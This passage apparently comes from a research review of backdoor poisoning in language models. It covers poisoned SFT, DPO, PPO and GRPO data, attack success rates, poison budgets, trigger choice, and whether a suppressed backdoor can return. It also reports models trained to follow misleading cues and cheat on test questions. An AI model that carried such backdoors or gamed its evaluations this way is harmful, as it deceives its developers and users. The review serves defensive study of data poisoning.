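Some backdoors from poisoned SFT do survive later training, including those in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents and in *Thought-Transfer*. In one case, later training made the backdoor stronger. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used poisoned demonstrations to teach Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, to send questions to a server the attacker controlled. After SFT, the models did this at most 0.2% of the time. After the researchers ran GRPO with clean data and ordinary rewards for correct answers, the rate rose to 40–98% on prompts like those in the training data and 13–30% on unfamiliar ones.

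Training increased the use of the server because the server gave correct answers more often than the models did. Suppose a model writes four answers to a hard question, and only the one that used the server is right. The GRPO formula gives that answer an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6, so the model becomes more likely to use the server. In Qwen3-8B, the rate of server use stayed at 0% for the first 144 training steps and then climbed steeply. A developer who tested the model after SFT, or early in GRPO, would probably have found nothing wrong.

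When the poisoned demonstrations included a trigger, clean GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's rate of backdoor behaviour on unfamiliar triggered prompts from about 1% to 30%, while the rate without the trigger stayed at zero. The trigger was a phrase common in public training datasets, so it also appeared in the clean GRPO prompts, contrary to the usual assumption that later training stages contain no triggered prompts. The rewards also favoured the backdoor.

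However, an attacker would need several conditions to hold. The developer's training system has to allow connections to the internet, and the attacker's server has to stay available throughout the run. The planted behaviour also has to earn more reward than the alternatives, which most harmful behaviour would not. Finally, the backdoor had to be strong enough before GRPO began. When Lai and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3-8B with less poison in the SFT data, the same 600 steps of GRPO did not amplify the backdoor.

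## The view that the poison is suppressed and can return

Later alignment training might stop a backdoor from working without removing it. Sanderson and colleagues write that alignment "deactivates rather than eliminates" backdoors planted during supervised fine-tuning. In their tests, the attack success rate fell to near zero in every model after clean alignment. Optimists cite similar results but interpret them differently. If the backdoor is only dormant, a little more poison could restore it, even in a model that a developer has tested with the attacker's exact trigger.

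There is a plausible mechanism for this. Standard safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, according to earlier research cited by He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. A model that has learned to open with an apology may still be able to continue a harmful answer once it has started one. A small amount of later training that changed the opening could bring back the harmful answers.

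Experiments on image classifiers have found dormant backdoors. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* started with classifiers that various clean-up methods had brought to a very low attack success rate (ASR), and trained them for five more passes on data containing fewer than 1% as many poisoned examples as had planted the backdoor. The cleaned classifiers all regained the backdoor quickly, while classifiers that had never had it did not learn it from so little poison. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) measured how much faster a lost backdoor is relearned. In one test with 1% of the data poisoned, a classifier that had never had the backdoor needed 15 passes to reach an ASR of 82%, while classifiers that had lost it passed that level in 3 to 6.

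The clean-up methods had therefore suppressed the backdoors without erasing them. But these classifiers only label pictures, and the clean-up did not involve training on preferences or rewards. Sanderson and colleagues' experiments are the main evidence that backdoors are also suppressed in this way in chat models.

### Poison in two stages

Sanderson and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their SFT data had 20,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca and 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. They report SFT poison as a share of the refusals, so 2% means 90 poisoned demonstrations, or 0.37% of all the SFT data. Those 90 were enough for an ASR of over 90% before alignment, which fits Souly and colleagues' finding that 50 to 90 poisoned examples could plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo.

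The models were then trained with either DPO or PPO on Anthropic's harmlessness preferences. In Qwen3 1.7B, clean DPO reduced the attack success rate to 0%, even after SFT with 4% of the refusals poisoned.

They then poisoned the preference data as well. In a random share of the pairs, they added the same trigger phrase to the prompt and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. The table gives the results for DPO on Qwen3 1.7B. The pair counts are based on the assumption that they used all 42,537 pairs in that part of the dataset.

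| Refusals poisoned in SFT | Preference pairs poisoned in DPO | ASR after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% (180 examples) | none | 0% |
| none | 1.5% (about 640 pairs) | 92.8% |
| none | 2% (about 850 pairs) | 100% |
| 2% (90 examples) | 0.5% (about 210 pairs) | 60.8% |
| 0.5% (about 22 examples) | 1% (about 425 pairs) | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that an adversary does better by splitting a fixed budget of 1.5% between the two stages than by using it all in one. However, the stages' datasets differ greatly in size, so adding the percentages does not give a meaningful total. The split looks even better when counted in examples, because it used about 450 poisoned examples and slightly outperformed a single-stage attack that used about 640. Sanderson and colleagues also describe the fourth row, 2% plus 0.5%, as a larger budget than 0.5% plus 1%, but it contains only about 300 examples.

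They call their overall finding the "single-attacker illusion", meaning that each attack looks negligible alone and the danger appears only when the attacks are combined. For DPO, this description fits only the SFT poison, because the other attack works on 92.8% of triggered prompts by itself.

This view fits the PPO results much better. The adversary poisons the preference pairs that train the reward model, and the same poisoned data supplies prompts for PPO. When 5% of the pairs were poisoned but the SFT data was clean, the attack success rate stayed near zero. It fell to near zero when 2% of the refusals in the SFT data were poisoned but the preference pairs were clean. When both datasets were poisoned, the attack largely succeeded in the larger models, but Qwen3 1.7B resisted it even with 10% of the pairs poisoned.

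The paper labels its grid of attack success rates for PPO as results for Qwen3 1.7B, but elsewhere describes that model as entirely resistant, so it is unclear which model the grid covers. However, separate results for Llama-3 8B show the same pattern. A reward model trained on clean data scored triggered answers differently from untriggered ones only when both stages contained poison.

Those scores are a useful second measure because the ASR is crude. Sanderson and colleagues count an answer as compliant if it accepts the request, even if it contains only an offer to help. The reward model tends to give lower scores to answers with more harmful detail. By that measure, more SFT poison made the triggered answers more harmful even when the ASR hardly changed.

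### Did the backdoor come back, or did it never leave?

Sanderson and colleagues infer from the combined attacks that clean alignment had only deactivated the SFT backdoor. This does not follow, because the new poison was introduced during alignment, while the SFT backdoor was still active. In the DPO run with 1% of pairs poisoned and 16 pairs per update, a poisoned pair appeared on average about once every six updates, so the model never trained for long on clean pairs alone. The poisoned pairs may have prevented clean training from removing the backdoor.

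The PPO results have a similar explanation. PPO can reinforce only the answers the model writes. Poisoning 5% of the preference data produces about 2,100 prompts with the trigger. Suppose the model answers each one once. If SFT has left it with an ASR of 90%, it will write about 1,900 harmful answers, and the poisoned reward model will tend to score them highly. If the SFT data was clean and the model complies with only one triggered request in a thousand, it will write about two harmful answers, leaving PPO almost nothing to reinforce, however badly the attacker has corrupted the reward model.

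A clean reward model would give those 1,900 harmful answers low scores, and PPO would train the model to stop writing them. This explains all three PPO results, in which each kind of poison fails alone but the two succeed together. The explanation works equally well if clean PPO erases the backdoor completely, so it does not require a dormant backdoor.

In DPO, the attacker's pairs already contain the harmful answers, so training does not depend on what the model writes. This would explain why poisoned preferences worked alone in DPO but not in PPO. SFT poison could still help by partly establishing the backdoor before DPO starts. This is consistent with the ASR of Qwen3 1.7B, which rose faster during DPO when the poison was split between the SFT and preference data than when it was all in the preference data.

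Two other experiments come closer to testing for a dormant backdoor. In one, Sanderson and colleagues imagined two adversaries who don't know about each other and use different triggers. Using Llama-3 8B, they poisoned 1% of the refusals with one trigger and 1% of the DPO pairs with the other, so nothing in the preference data directly maintained the SFT backdoor. After DPO, answers to harmful requests had a mean reward score of 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger.

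The SFT trigger still seemed to have a small effect, which would be weak survival. But the phrase might slightly lower the score in any model, or the model might have partly confused it with the DPO trigger. A comparison model with clean SFT data and the same poisoned preferences could rule out both explanations. When the second adversary instead poisoned 3% of the pairs used to train the reward model for PPO, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect. So the results give little reason to think that independent adversaries with different triggers would help each other much.

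In the other experiment, Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 8B went through poisoned SFT, then clean DPO, then PPO with 5% of the reward model's training pairs poisoned. The backdoor did not return in the last stage, as it might have if clean DPO had left it dormant and easy to restore. Sanderson and colleagues describe the clean DPO stage as a filter that stopped reward poisoning from reactivating the backdoor. By contrast, a backdoor planted during DPO lasted into PPO when the reward model was poisoned.

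This is the only one of their tests in which the old backdoor could have come back after clean alignment, and the result counts against the claim that the backdoor comes back easily. But it is weak evidence of erasure, because PPO is a poor way to restore a behaviour that has stopped appearing. If the model refuses nearly every triggered request after clean DPO, the poisoned reward model again has almost no harmful answers to reward, so the backdoor could fail to return whether it was dormant or erased.

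### An experiment that could settle it

The missing experiment is the relearning test from the opening section, using new poisoned examples that do not depend on the model already misbehaving. Researchers could train two copies of Llama-3 8B on Sanderson and colleagues' SFT data, one with 90 poisoned refusals and the other with the original 90. They would put both copies through the same clean DPO and check that the trigger no longer worked on the first. They would then train both on the same small sets of new poisoned demonstrations, perhaps 5, 10, 20 and 40, and measure the ASR after each set.

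If the copy with the old poison learned the backdoor from fewer examples than the other copy, clean DPO had only suppressed the backdoor. Each copy would need several training runs, because a difference of a few examples could easily be chance. The test would also need a second trigger that neither copy had seen before. If the previously poisoned copy learned that backdoor faster too, it would have become easier to corrupt in general, which is different from retaining one particular backdoor.

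An easier version could reuse the preference data. Sanderson and colleagues mixed about 425 poisoned pairs into the DPO data at random. The new experiment could put those pairs after the roughly 42,100 clean ones and compare the two copies again. Any advantage for the copy with poisoned SFT data would then have to come from something that survived training on the clean pairs.

Work on other kinds of misbehaviour shows that such tests can reveal differences that the ASR does not show. He and colleagues trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions. In 80% of the 2,000 training examples, the prompt contained a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, and the models learned to give that answer. They then trained the models on 1,000 questions that had such a cue but were paired with correct reasoning, and measured how often a cue still changed a right answer to the wrong one it pointed to.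 The table shows three of the methods they compared, with the original models for reference.

| Model | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 26.1% | 19.8% |
| After learning to cheat | 70.3% | 71.9% |
| After SFT on correct answers | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| After GRPO | 6.6% | 74.8% |
| After PEARL | 2.0% | 1.6% |

PEARL is the paper's own variant of GRPO. It makes the model continue from partway through recorded cheating answers and rewards it for recovering, so the training reaches beyond the first few tokens. Ordinary GRPO failed completely on Qwen3-4B, probably partly because all four answers to a question often followed the cue and earned the same reward.

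He and colleagues then trained the repaired models further, either on the original cheating data or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. The cheating was often easy to reactivate after SFT, while PEARL usually had the lowest reactivation rates. On Qwen3-4B, however, SFT held up better than PEARL against a large amount of new cheating data. Still, two repaired models can misbehave at similarly low rates and differ in how well the repair lasts, which is the central claim of the suppression view.

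These tests do not show that ordinary alignment suppresses a planted backdoor. The cheating models learned from about 1,600 bad examples, far more than the 90 that Sanderson and colleagues used, and the repair data contained the kinds of cue that caused the cheating. A developer who doesn't know about the poison has no such data. The durability tests also compare one repair method with another, but distinguishing suppression from erasure requires a comparison with a model that never learned to cheat.

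### How much reward poisoning can do alone

Rando and Tramèr reported in 2023 that reward poisoning can work alone, which makes the PPO results more surprising. In their attack, a malicious annotator added a trigger to some prompts in the same Anthropic preference data and swapped the labels. They tested Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

Corrupting the reward model was easy. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter version gave the safer answer the higher score.

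| Preference pairs poisoned | Prompts without the trigger | Prompts with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| none | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (212 pairs) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Averaged over both model sizes, poisoning 0.5% of the data cut the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts from about 75% to 44%. A developer who tested it only on ordinary prompts would have seen no damage.

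The chat model was much harder to corrupt. After PPO, the backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the pairs were poisoned, ten times as much. The table suggests that this is partly because 0.5% poison gives PPO only a weak and inconsistent push toward harm. At that level, the reward model still scored the safer answer higher on 42.5% of triggered pairs. Reversing all its original judgements would have lowered that figure to about 27%, and 5% poison brought it close to that. Rando and Tramèr also found that the reward model's mistakes became more confident as the amount of poison increased.

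They add that preference training may tolerate some bad labels because honest annotators often disagree. A second pass of PPO lowered the threshold from 5% to 3%, though the backdoor was weaker than with 5% and one pass. An attack limited to requests about murder also worked at 3%, but it had little effect on other kinds of harm.

However, these runs did not test reward poisoning alone, because Rando and Tramèr first trained the chat model by SFT on the preferred answers from the same poisoned dataset. They say in a footnote that they did this for simplicity and that the attack also works with clean SFT data. If that is right, it conflicts with Sanderson and colleagues' finding that 5% reward poisoning had almost no effect on its own.

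The results may differ because PPO can reinforce harmful answers only if the model gives some during training. Sanderson and colleagues' SFT data included 4,500 explicit refusals, so a model with clean SFT data would hardly ever comply with a harmful request. Rando and Tramèr's SFT data had no special set of refusals, and their unpoisoned models became considerably less harmful during PPO, so those models were still giving some harmful answers when PPO began. A poisoned reward model could have rewarded those answers. But the two groups also used different models and training settings, possibly including a different penalty for moving away from the reference model. Repeating Sanderson and colleagues' experiment without the 4,500 refusals would directly test whether the refusals explain the difference.

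The SFT poison in the two papers also differed greatly. Rando and Tramèr trained some models by SFT alone on data with 5% or 10% poison, and the backdoor did not carry over to new prompts and topics. Sanderson and colleagues got an ASR above 90% from 90 demonstrations whose answers plainly complied with harmful requests. Swapping the labels on a preference pair only promotes the answer a labeller rejected, which may be fairly mild. In one pair that Sanderson and colleagues print, the prompt asks how to attack a politician and neither answer gives any help. SFT poison made from such pairs is probably much weaker than poison an adversary writes from scratch, so Rando and Tramèr's result does not show that SFT poison is generally harmless.

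*GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) later followed Rando and Tramèr's training sequence but used less poison in both stages and poisoned only violent requests. With 1% of the preference data poisoned and a rare word as the trigger, Gemma-2B gave harmful answers to 67.5% of triggered violent requests after DPO and 62.5% after PPO. The narrower target probably helped, as it did with the requests about murder. Gemma-2B was also not very safe to begin with, giving harmful answers to 22.7% of inputs outside the target group after both DPO and PPO. Because the poison was again in both SFT and preference training, the result cannot show how much each stage contributed.

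### Is DPO easier to poison than PPO?

Sanderson and colleagues' results suggest that DPO is more vulnerable to poisoning than PPO, but the difference depends on how the attacker chooses the pairs to poison. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) poisoned the same Anthropic data and trained three 7-billion-parameter models with DPO. When they chose the pairs at random, they needed to poison 4% to 5% of the data, about as much as Rando and Tramèr needed for PPO.

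They then trained a model on clean data first and poisoned the pairs on which it most strongly favoured the preferred answer. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned models' answers from 1 to 5. After five passes of DPO, Llama 2 7B scored 3.42 with 0.5% of the pairs selected and poisoned this way, almost the same as the 3.43 it scored with 4% poisoned at random. After two passes, it had scored only 2.09 with the selected pairs, against 2.45 with the random ones, so the smaller set needed more training to have the same effect. Rando and Tramèr had tried a similar method with PPO, picking the pairs with the largest gap in reward, and found no consistent advantage.

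This attacker needs far more access than an annotator has. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that the attacker can train a copy of the target model on the clean dataset and choose freely among all the pairs. The best pairs also differed between models. The top 0.5% for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B overlapped by 22%, and Llama 2 7B shared almost none with either. Without a trigger, even carefully chosen poison had to cover about 25% of the data, which is more than any realistic attacker could poison unnoticed.

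Sanderson and colleagues succeeded with 1.5% on Qwen3 1.7B, so the 4% to 5% figure for random pairs is not a general threshold either. They trained all of that model's weights during DPO, whereas Pathmanathan and colleagues trained adapters, which may be harder to backdoor.

The effect of poisoning can vary widely between models. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models with an attack meant to make them mention a brand or a political topic when a trigger appeared. With 3% of the preference pairs poisoned, the average increase in mentions ranged from 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9B to 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others.

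Fu and colleagues also found that the effect grew exponentially with the share of poisoned pairs, and they take this as a warning that even a tiny amount can change a model dramatically. Their own formulas suggest otherwise. For Llama-3-8B and mentions of Tesla, the fitted relation is

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41,$$

where $f$ is the frequency of mentions and $r$ is the poisoned share of the data. Poisoning 0.1% of the pairs raises the frequency by only about 15%, from 0.060% to 0.070% of answers. At 3%, the formula gives a 74-fold increase, to about 4.5%. An exponential curve is flat at the start, so on this evidence a small dose of preference poison does very little.

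The same attack was much stronger when Fu and colleagues poisoned the SFT data. The average increase in mentions rose from 3.6 to 86.4 points for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, and from 42.5 to 95.3 points for Llama-3-8B. This supports the idea that demonstrations are the easier place to plant a behaviour. It does not show whether the behaviour would last, because they do not describe a clean preference stage after the poisoned SFT.

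Researchers tried two ways of removing backdoors planted through preferences. The poisoned Llama-3-8B mentioned Trump in 7,397 of 8,552 answers to triggered prompts. SFT on triggered prompts with clean answers cut this to 18, and preference training that treated the poisoned answers as rejected cut it to 0. An unpoisoned model mentioned Trump 36 times, so the second method made the model avoid the name altogether instead of returning it to its original state. A relearning test could show whether the model still retained the association.

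### Poisoned data with automatic rewards

Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their experiments. They argue that when fixed rules score the answers, an attacker has no preference labels to corrupt. This rules out the attack they studied, but an attacker can still tamper with the training examples. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which scores answers to mathematics and programming problems with an automatic check. They poisoned less than 2% of the training set, without changing the checking program, so that harmful answers earned high rewards and refusals earned negative ones.

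The backdoor worked in models of various sizes and did not reduce their performance on ordinary tasks. When the trigger was present, safety performance on several benchmarks fell by an average of 73%. Guo and colleagues planted this backdoor in the reward stage, so their result is not evidence that SFT poison lasts. But if a dormant SFT backdoor exists, an adversary may still be able to revive it even when the developer avoids human preference data.

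## Does later training work against the poisoned behaviour?

The three views differ mainly on what clean preference or reward training does when a prompt contains the trigger. Optimists think it pushes the model away from the planted behaviour even then. People who expect the poison to survive think it hardly changes the model's responses to those prompts. The suppression view is that it only makes the behaviour rare. Part of this disagreement can be settled mathematically, because PPO's objective has an exact solution.

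### Prompts that training covers

For a single prompt $x$, PPO with a KL penalty tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Define a new model $\pi^*$ by multiplying each answer's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

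Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this for the reward in $J$ cancels the reference model and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$. An answer's new probability is therefore proportional to its old one times $e^{r/\beta}$.

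Suppose a poisoned model gives either a harmful or a safe answer to a triggered prompt, and gives the harmful one 95% of the time, so the odds of harm are 19 to 1. To reduce the probability of harm to 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, training has to shrink the odds by a factor of $19\times 99=1{,}881$. The natural logarithm of 1,881 is about 7.5, so the safe answer's reward has to exceed the harmful one's by about $7.5\beta$.

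This is a modest requirement for a reward model. Sanderson and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.3 for PPO, which makes the necessary lead about 2.3 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller would choose the safe answer about 91% of the time with that lead. For DPO they set $\beta$ to 0.1, and the equivalent figure is 68%. Later training with a sound reward model can therefore remove a planted behaviour on any prompt it covers thoroughly.

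The same formula also gives some support to the suppression view. If an unpoisoned model gives the harmful answer 1% of the time, training it with the same reward and the same $\beta$ lowers that rate to about five in a million, while the poisoned model's rate falls to 1%. The odds of the harmful answer are 1,881 times higher in the poisoned model both before and after training. A larger reward gap would make the behaviour too rare to detect in either model, but wouldn't change that factor. At the exact solution, KL-penalised training therefore makes the planted behaviour rare but leaves it relatively more likely in the poisoned model. Whether the poisoned model would also relearn the behaviour faster depends on its weights, which the formula doesn't describe.

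Real training also approaches the solution at an uneven rate. If GRPO samples four answers to a prompt that the model answers harmfully 95% of the time, all four will be harmful in about 81% of groups, and those groups may provide no training signal. Once the harmful rate has fallen to 1%, all four answers will be safe in about 96% of groups, and most of the training signal disappears again.

### Prompts that training never covers

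PPO optimises an average over the training prompts, so the model's behaviour on any other prompt has no effect on the score. If a model stored its answer to each prompt separately, a backdoor whose trigger was absent from the training prompts and that worked 95% of the time would still work 95% of the time after training, even with a perfect reward model.

If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million and the developer trains on 50,000 prompts, the chance that the trigger appears at all is about 5%. In a million prompts, it would appear once on average.

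Any change on triggered prompts therefore has to come through generalisation. Models don't store answers separately, and an update that changes the response to one prompt also changes the responses to others that depend on the same weights. Let $s(x)$ be the log-odds of the harmful answer on a training prompt $x$, and $s(x')$ the same quantity on a triggered prompt $x'$. A small gradient step that changes the first by $\Delta s(x)$ changes the second by about

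$$\Delta s(x')\approx\frac{\nabla s(x)\cdot\nabla s(x')}{\|\nabla s(x)\|^2}\,\Delta s(x).$$

The fraction measures how much the two prompts depend on the same weights. It is 1 if training on one prompt moves the other equally, and 0 if the two are independent. It is closely related to the product of gradients that Kurita and colleagues used to predict whether fine-tuning would damage a backdoor.

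If the overlap were one half, lowering the triggered log-odds by 7.5 would require lowering the untriggered ones by 15. A model that complied with 2% of ordinary harmful requests would then comply with about six in a billion. PPO could hardly lower the log-odds that far, because the model would stop writing harmful answers long before that point, but DPO could keep lowering them.

Sanderson and colleagues' clean PPO nevertheless brought the attack success rate near zero. One possible reason is that the harmlessness preferences they used include many mild or merely awkward prompts, such as one about why some people refuse a vaccine. A model trained to refuse blatant requests would still vary in how well it answered these prompts, so the reward model could score some answers higher than others. Training on those scores could make the model more careful in general, including on triggered requests.

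### How the SFT model shapes the later stages

The poisoned SFT model also affects the training meant to correct it. It is usually the reference model, and the reward model often starts as a copy of it. In reinforcement learning, it also generates the first answers that the reward model compares.

The factor of 1,881 in the example above is preserved because the poisoned model serves as the reference model. In DPO, too, Sanderson and colleagues measured every change relative to the poisoned model. But when they ran PPO after DPO, they used the DPO-trained model as the reference. If clean DPO had already made the backdoor rare, the PPO penalty kept the model near that cleaner state. This may be part of why clean DPO protected their models against later reward poisoning.

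Without the penalty, the model would still tend to stay close to its starting point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. They gave GRPO a simple reward for success and no KL penalty. When both performed equally well on the new task, the GRPO models' scores on six unrelated benchmarks had barely fallen, while the SFT models' scores had fallen substantially. The GRPO models' answers had also shifted much less from the original model's.

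How much a model forgets seems to depend on whether it wrote the answers it trains on. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, divide training methods into off-policy methods, such as SFT and the usual form of DPO, which use answers from elsewhere, and on-policy methods, such as PPO and GRPO, which use answers the model has just written. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether this difference or the use of incorrect answers explained their result. An on-policy method that learned only from correct answers behaved like GRPO, and an off-policy method that learned from both correct and incorrect answers behaved like SFT. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the small amount of forgetting to on-policy data rather than to the KL penalty.

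Shenfeld and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the model closest to the starting one among all those that always earn the reward. Suppose a poisoned model writes correct programs half the time, and 40% of the correct ones contain a line that an attacker planted. If the reward depends only on correctness, the closest model that always earns it would write only correct programs, and 40% of them would still contain the line.

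Two of the agent experiments fit this account. In Zhan and colleagues' coding agents, clean SFT removed most of the backdoor and GRPO barely reduced what remained. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, GRPO was strong enough to greatly improve the models' accuracy at writing terminal commands, yet it left the attacker's command in place. However, Shenfeld and colleagues measured the loss of ordinary skills built up over long training, and a backdoor learned from 90 examples may be more fragile.

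The on-policy effect does not apply to every preference stage. In InstructGPT, the developer's own models wrote the answers that labellers ranked, but a developer who runs DPO on a public dataset uses answers from other models. The poisoned model then does not influence which answers appear in the pairs.

A reward model can also inherit traits from the language model it was built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about freedom and success, and the Gemma-based models to words about love and relationships. One developer had trained a Llama-based model and a Gemma-based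 model on the same preference data, and their highest-scoring answers were variants of "Freedom" and "Love" respectively.

To check that the starting model caused the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With a second dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to bring the two close together, and a Qwen-based reward model still differed from both after that many. Sanderson and colleagues' preference dataset was smaller, at about 42,500 pairs.

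This is only indirect evidence about poison. The traits came from pretraining, which involves far more text than a few hundred planted demonstrations, and Christian and colleagues trained adapters, which may preserve more of the starting model than full training would. But even partial inheritance could matter. In the worked example, a reward lead of $7.5\beta$ cut the probability of the harmful answer to 1%. If the reward model had inherited enough of the backdoor to halve that lead on triggered prompts, the probability would fall only to about 30%.

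Developers can avoid this particular problem by starting the reward model from something other than the SFT model. To grade answers, Sanderson and colleagues used a clean reward model built from the original base model.

### Comparing the experiments

If later training's effect on triggered prompts depends on generalisation, the content of the later data should matter more than whether it contains the trigger. Training a model to refuse harmful requests might remove a backdoor that makes it comply with them, but not one that makes it produce gibberish. The table sorts the main experiments by whether the later data opposes the poisoned behaviour and whether it contains the trigger. Later data counts as opposing a behaviour if the examples demonstrate or reward a direct alternative, such as a refusal, but not if they are ordinary work in which the behaviour doesn't appear.

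| Study | Behaviour planted | Did later data oppose it? | Did later data contain the trigger? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo and Pythia | Switching to German | Yes | No | Below 30% and near zero |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Harmful compliance | Yes | No | Near zero |
| Cui and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B | Refusing a sentiment task | Yes | No | 87% to 2% |
| *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* | Harmful compliance | Yes | No | No consistent difference from unpoisoned models |
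| Pathmanathan and colleagues, 5% poison | Harmful answers to reworded prompts | Yes | No | 57% to 47% |
| Fu and colleagues, repair by SFT | Naming a politician | Yes | Yes | 86% to 0.2% |
| Souly and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful compliance | No | No | Near zero after 100,000 examples |
| Zhan and colleagues | Leaking a credentials file | No | No | 100% to between 7% and 20% |
| *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* | Writing gibberish | No | No | Up to 100% |
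| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, largest model | Running an attacker's command | No | No | 92.0% after SFT, 92.7% after GRPO |
| Bouger and colleagues, clean text | Language switches and fixed sentences | No | No | Unchanged |
| Lai and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Sending questions to an attacker's server | No, rewards favoured it | Yes | About 1% to 30% |

The percentages aren't comparable across rows, since one study counts any hit in 32 tries and another uses a reward model's cutoff, so the direction of change is more informative. In five of the six experiments where the later data opposed the poisoned behaviour, the behaviour ended up weak or absent, usually without the trigger appearing in that data. Where the later data did not oppose the behaviour, outcomes ranged from near-complete removal to a large increase.

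Including the trigger in later training does not seem to be enough to remove the poisoned behaviour. Fu and colleagues paired it with clean answers in their repair data, and the behaviour almost disappeared. Lai and colleagues included it in their GRPO prompts but used rewards that favoured the behaviour, so each triggered prompt could reinforce it.

Four of the studies used the same public harmlessness data from Anthropic, which makes them easier to compare. In Sanderson and colleagues' study, DPO on these preferences removed harmful compliance. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* included the preferred answers in its SFT data, after a safety classifier had filtered out unsafe ones, and used the dataset again for DPO. Harmful compliance was absent afterwards, but gibberish remained. The command backdoor also remained after SFT and DPO on harmlessness data. On the whole, training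 on this data worked against the kind of behaviour it concerns but not against unrelated behaviour.

Pathmanathan and colleagues' backdoor is the exception among the four, because safety training only weakened it. They poisoned up to about 3,750 preference pairs, whereas Sanderson and colleagues used at most 180 poisoned demonstrations, so the amount of poisoned data may explain the difference.

### Counterexamples and confounds

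Training that opposes a backdoor doesn't always remove it. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, describes backdoors that resisted supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Souly and colleagues compare their results with Hubinger and colleagues' 2024 experiments, in which supervised training was the most effective of the defences, especially in smaller models. The backdoors in those experiments came from large amounts of malicious data, which again suggests that a strong enough backdoor can survive training that opposes it.

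Later training doesn't always have to oppose the poisoned behaviour to weaken it. In Souly and colleagues' Llama experiment, training on harmless instructions alone almost eliminated the backdoor. Research on the reverse problem, in which ordinary training damages a model's safety, supports this. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to make models safer and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. Nothing in those problems opposes refusing a harmful request, but the models' safety scores still fell, and they fell further the more the fine-tuning had shifted the models' answers.

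Enough unrelated training can apparently erode an earlier behaviour, whether a developer or an attacker put it there. This supports the argument that poisoned behaviour fades, but it is a problem for a developer who relies on safety training to suppress a backdoor. Mathematics or coding training after the safety stage could erode that suppression too. These experiments can't show whether the backdoor would then return or would have eroded as well.

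The amount of training differs enormously between the rows. Souly and colleagues used 2,000 opposing examples on Pythia but 100,000 harmless instructions on Llama.

The number of examples is also a poor measure of how much a training stage changes a model's behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues found that, in a small image classifier, KL divergence from the original model on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. In language models, KL divergence explained 71%. The earlier estimate of how far DPO and GRPO could have moved the weights in the command experiments is therefore weak evidence of how much of a backdoor they could have removed.

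How a backdoor was trained into a model also affects how well it survives clean training. Souly and colleagues compared Pythia models poisoned with different mixtures of clean and poisoned batches. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps of clean training. They conclude that persistence can't be reduced to a single number, and leave open what determines it. A study that measures survival at only one point in clean training might therefore rank two backdoors in the wrong order.

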